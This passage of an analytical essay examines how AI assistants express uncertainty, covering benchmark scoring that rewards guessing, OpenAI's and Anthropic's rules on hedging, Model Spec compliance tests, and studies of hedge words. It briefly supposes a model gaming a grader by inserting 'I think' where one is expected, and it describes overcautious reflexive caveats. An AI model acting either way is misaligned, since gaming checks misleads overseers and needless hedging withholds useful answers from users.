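This weakness affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version in which AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of 100 points: 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that abstained on every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, the same as one that answered every question and got half right.

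The formula can even lower a model's score when the model learns more. By these weights, Fable 5.2 earns about 10 of the 15 points. If it learned to answer correctly every question it now leaves unanswered or half-answered, and made the same errors as before, its accuracy would rise to 88%. But every response that wasn't right would now be wrong, so its hallucination rate would be 100% and it would earn only 8.8 points. By contrast, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones would rise from 67 to 76.

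Most of the index still gives no credit for admitting doubt. Five of the other benchmarks, worth half of the total, count only whether the model passes a task or gets the answer right. One of them is a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which prompts the model for a confidence figure, but that figure doesn't affect the index score. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that gives no credit for any task containing a serious fabrication, such as a false citation, however good the rest is. But a model that submitted nothing would also score zero, so an unsure model still loses no points by attempting the task.

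Developers differ in which figure they put first. Kalai and colleagues note that Google used accuracy as its headline result on SimpleQA when it launched Gemini 3 in 2025, although the benchmark's creators had not intended this. Anthropic has reported a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It says that a model called Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. The change would have looked like an improvement if judged by accuracy alone.

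## What developers ask of assistants, and what assistants do

Developers can learn from benchmarks which answers will earn points. Some also publish rules for how their assistants should answer people, and a few of those rules come close to a default norm of calibrated uncertainty. One is the "Express uncertainty" section of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of intended behaviour, which was updated in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

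As a rule of thumb, the assistant should mention its uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. This matters more when the assistant is less sure or when a wrong answer could do more harm.

The Spec explains this rule mostly through examples. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", which is a 32-character string calculated from the word. This hash appears all over the web, so the assistant can give it from memory, and adding "If I remember correctly" to the right hash is a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is not widely known, so the assistant should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash breaks the rule even if the assistant says "I believe" first, and leaving out that hedge makes the error worse.

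Several examples address needless hedging. An assistant asked why one company wants to buy another should pass on what has been reported and note that neither company has confirmed it. Replying only that it's hard to say is a violation, and so is calling a difficult math problem too hard without trying it. The assistant should leave out doubtful details that aren't essential.

### A ranking without a threshold

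OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used nearly the same order to judge reward models. But an order alone can't tell an assistant when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Here are two sets of values that both fit the ranking:

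| Outcome | Harsh on confident errors | Mild on confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged, right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged, wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confident, wrong | −2 | −0.6 |

With the harsh values, an assistant does best by abstaining when its chance of being right is below about 38%, hedging up to about 88%, and answering flatly above that. With the mild values, it should never hedge, and a flat answer is best whenever that chance is above 37.5%. An assistant that is 60% sure of KVOS would hedge under the harsh values and state the name as fact under the mild ones. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that high stakes call for more caution, but it gives no figure for either.

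The 2025 rules also told the assistant to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asked for them. When its best guess could well be wrong, the assistant should say "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". For uncertain quantities, it should use round numbers or a range. For example, it could give the number of extinct species of large animals as "over 100" or "100–150", but not "127".

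This rule would have allowed "I think it was KVOS" but not "Probably KVOS, about 60% sure". The reasonable case for it is that a percentage looks like a measurement, and models' percentages are often wrong. But "I think" could mean 55% or 90%, so neither the user nor the developer can easily check whether the assistant used it well. People also accepted "a 57% chance" from human advisers more readily than "I am not sure, but".

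### The 2026 rules from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The Spec now organises its rules around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, and one of them is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. If the wording of a hedge counts as style, this change could discourage hedging, because the people who rate answers for preference training tend to favour answers without hedges.

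In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice. Guidelines are still weak defaults, so context can override them without anyone asking for an exception. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline of this kind in 2025. The rule against lying was stronger, and only an explicit instruction could override it.

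In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic explicitly asks Claude to be calibrated, to be open about its reasoning, and to be open and honest about its confidence in its conclusions, as a conscientious professional would be. Anthropic also discourages deliberate vagueness and lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. A constitution that emphasizes character can guide a model through cases nobody foresaw, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the model has violated it.

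Neither company's rules set a measurable target, for example that between 50% and 80% of the claims an assistant introduces with "I think" should be right. Directive 203 gave American intelligence analysts definitions of roughly this kind, although their agencies seldom checked the results.

### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI tests how often its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance, and only a 6 or 7 passes. The pass rates were 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

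The model that did the grading got the best result. Its grades may have been biased towards its own way of answering, though people had checked the notes it worked from. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because there are few conversations and they don't reflect how people use the models.

A test like this, with fewer than three conversations per clause, can't measure calibration. A grader can see whether a reply contains a suitable hedge, but not whether the model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones. A model could comply superficially by learning to write "I think" where a grader expects it. The factuality scores that developers publish don't account for hedging. Anthropic's right-minus-wrong score, for example, penalises a hedged error as heavily as a confident one.

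For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Staff then reviewed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

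Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once can't know that it gave a different answer the day before. The developer can find out by asking repeatedly, which is how the check that Kalai and colleagues tested catches errors. That check would miss mistakes the chatbot makes every time, such as giving an outdated figure or describing a rule without saying where it applies. For those mistakes, "as of last year" or "this is the rule in England" would help the user more than a percentage.

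Full Fact counts communicating uncertainty as part of transparency, along with citing sources, admitting limits and separating fact from opinion. A chatbot that hedges badly could therefore still do well on transparency by citing good sources. The 22 questions about British public life are also too few to show how often chatbots go wrong in general.

Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, makes the opposite complaint, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding small caveats even when the answer is simply yes or no. This is one person's impression, without a count. It is compatible with Full Fact's findings, though, because an assistant can hedge its opinions by reflex and still state last year's benefit rates as fact. Such an assistant hedges in the wrong places, so asking it to hedge more often or less often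 would not fix the problem.

### What a model means by "I think"

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so a developer could work out what the word means in that model's output and translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency: three versions of Gemini, three of GPT-5, five sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models.

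The researchers asked each model questions from 11 collections and picked out every sentence with a hedge. They then asked the model the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. If 8 out of 10 did not, the model's internal confidence in that sentence was 0.8. Averaging this score over all the sentences that contain "I think" gives the model's confidence when it uses the phrase in that collection.

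Within one collection, each phrase reflected a fairly stable level of confidence. For GPT-5, the average confidence for a phrase differed from the confidence behind individual new sentences by about 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one collection to another, the gap grew to 0.26. A developer who had worked out how much confidence "I think" reflects in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would often misjudge it on another.

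Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases hardly differed from one another. Within a collection, the typical spread between them was only 8% of their average. Its gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 look better, but there was little to get wrong in translating the phrases, and hedges that all mean nearly the same thing are not very informative.

Most of the models seemed to rank their phrases consistently from one collection to the next, but much of that consistency came from including sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user of these models could reasonably treat any hedge as a sign of doubt but shouldn't infer much from which hedge it is.

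Liu and Cohan told models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure, so the models may hedge differently in ordinary conversation. Internal confidence here measures only how consistently a model gives the same answer, not whether that answer is right.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) set an easier task, which did not require the model to judge its own knowledge. The model received 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event, such as a catastrophic flood or a patient's cancer. It then chose one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven to describe how certain the prediction was. The score ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. Models lost points for never using some of the phrases.

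GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were within about 8 percentage points, on average, of the probabilities that experts attach to them. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.70. The other six models, GPT-4.1-mini and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3, Mistral, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, did worse. No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. All of them used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Giving them the summary figures directly, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not help.

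The certainty scores may be a little unfair. Near the middle of the scale, the standard deviations of the estimates in the test ranged from about 2 to about 7 percentage points. None of the estimates varied enough to be called "completely uncertain", but a model that avoided the phrase lost points. When the researchers scored certainty by how widely the estimates varied, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

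The climate panel makes the same distinction with its two scales, and its authors have trouble with it too. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 could probably be trusted to turn "85%" into "likely", but it would be much less reliable at telling a reader whether the evidence behind the 85% is strong or weak.

### Fixed warnings and legal duties

Many AI products carry a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes. This notice can't be calibrated, because it doesn't state a probability. It is true whether the assistant is wrong once in a thousand answers or half the time, so no record of errors could disprove it.

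Adding a number would make the notice testable but not very useful. Suppose an assistant answers 900 routine questions a day and gets 98% of them right, along with 100 obscure ones, of which it gets 50% right. A notice saying "93% of answers are correct" would be accurate overall, but someone who asks only obscure questions, such as ones about old television schedules, would get a wrong answer about half the time.

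Newcomers can still learn from a fixed notice that fluent answers may be false. Its effect probably fades as people stop noticing it, and on some subjects they may not need it. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers no matter which confidence or source indicator came with them.

The law has so far focused more on general statements about a system than on the uncertainty of each answer. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. These systems must also be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A provider could meet that duty partly by showing a confidence figure with each result, but the Act does not specify one. Providers of general chatbots mostly have a lighter duty to make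 sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

Like the 93% above, an accuracy figure in a manual describes the system's average performance on a particular test. A testing laboratory doesn't always have to report its uncertainty either, but it must be able to work it out for a given measurement.

A law requiring assistants to state their confidence in each answer would be easy to write, but a developer could comply by attaching "80%" to every answer. To prevent that, a regulator would have to check samples of real answers for both calibration and discrimination, and decide which answers count as right.

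### Doubts that professionals talk through

In some professions, that last decision may be impossible. In Delacroix and colleagues' example, a physician decides whether to record a suspicion of domestic abuse. The note could protect the patient later, or endanger her if her partner reads it. No later event would prove that recording it had been 70% right, because scoring needs an outcome and the disagreement is partly about what a good outcome would be.

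A number could also end the discussion too early. If an assistant reported "record the suspicion: 72%", a busy physician might treat the question as answered. But the physician remains responsible for the choice, and colleagues who disagree about such a case usually learn something from explaining their reasons.

Few people would defend the 72%, but most such decisions contain factual questions that have answers. An assistant can give numbers for those and discuss the rest. It could estimate how often injuries like these have an accidental cause, say how good the evidence is, and set out the reasons for and against writing the note.

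A teacher may wonder whether a pupil who gets her fractions right understands them or has only memorised the steps. There is no agreed test for understanding, but an assistant could say there is about a 70% chance that the pupil will fail a question set out in an unfamiliar way, and the teacher can test that the next morning. What to do about it and whether the class can spare the time would still need discussion.

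Readers given both a number and a discussion may remember the number and skip the discussion, much as authors in medical journals printed confidence intervals and then ignored them. The assistant also has to decide which parts of a question are factual, and it could get that wrong. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, which made a similar distinction, an assistant asked for an opinion was to present it as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty about it. Newsroom America reports that under the 2026 revision, models should also follow relevant professional norms. If doctors and teachers agree on norms and write them down, this gives them some of the say that Delacroix and colleagues want them to have over how an assistant expresses these doubts.
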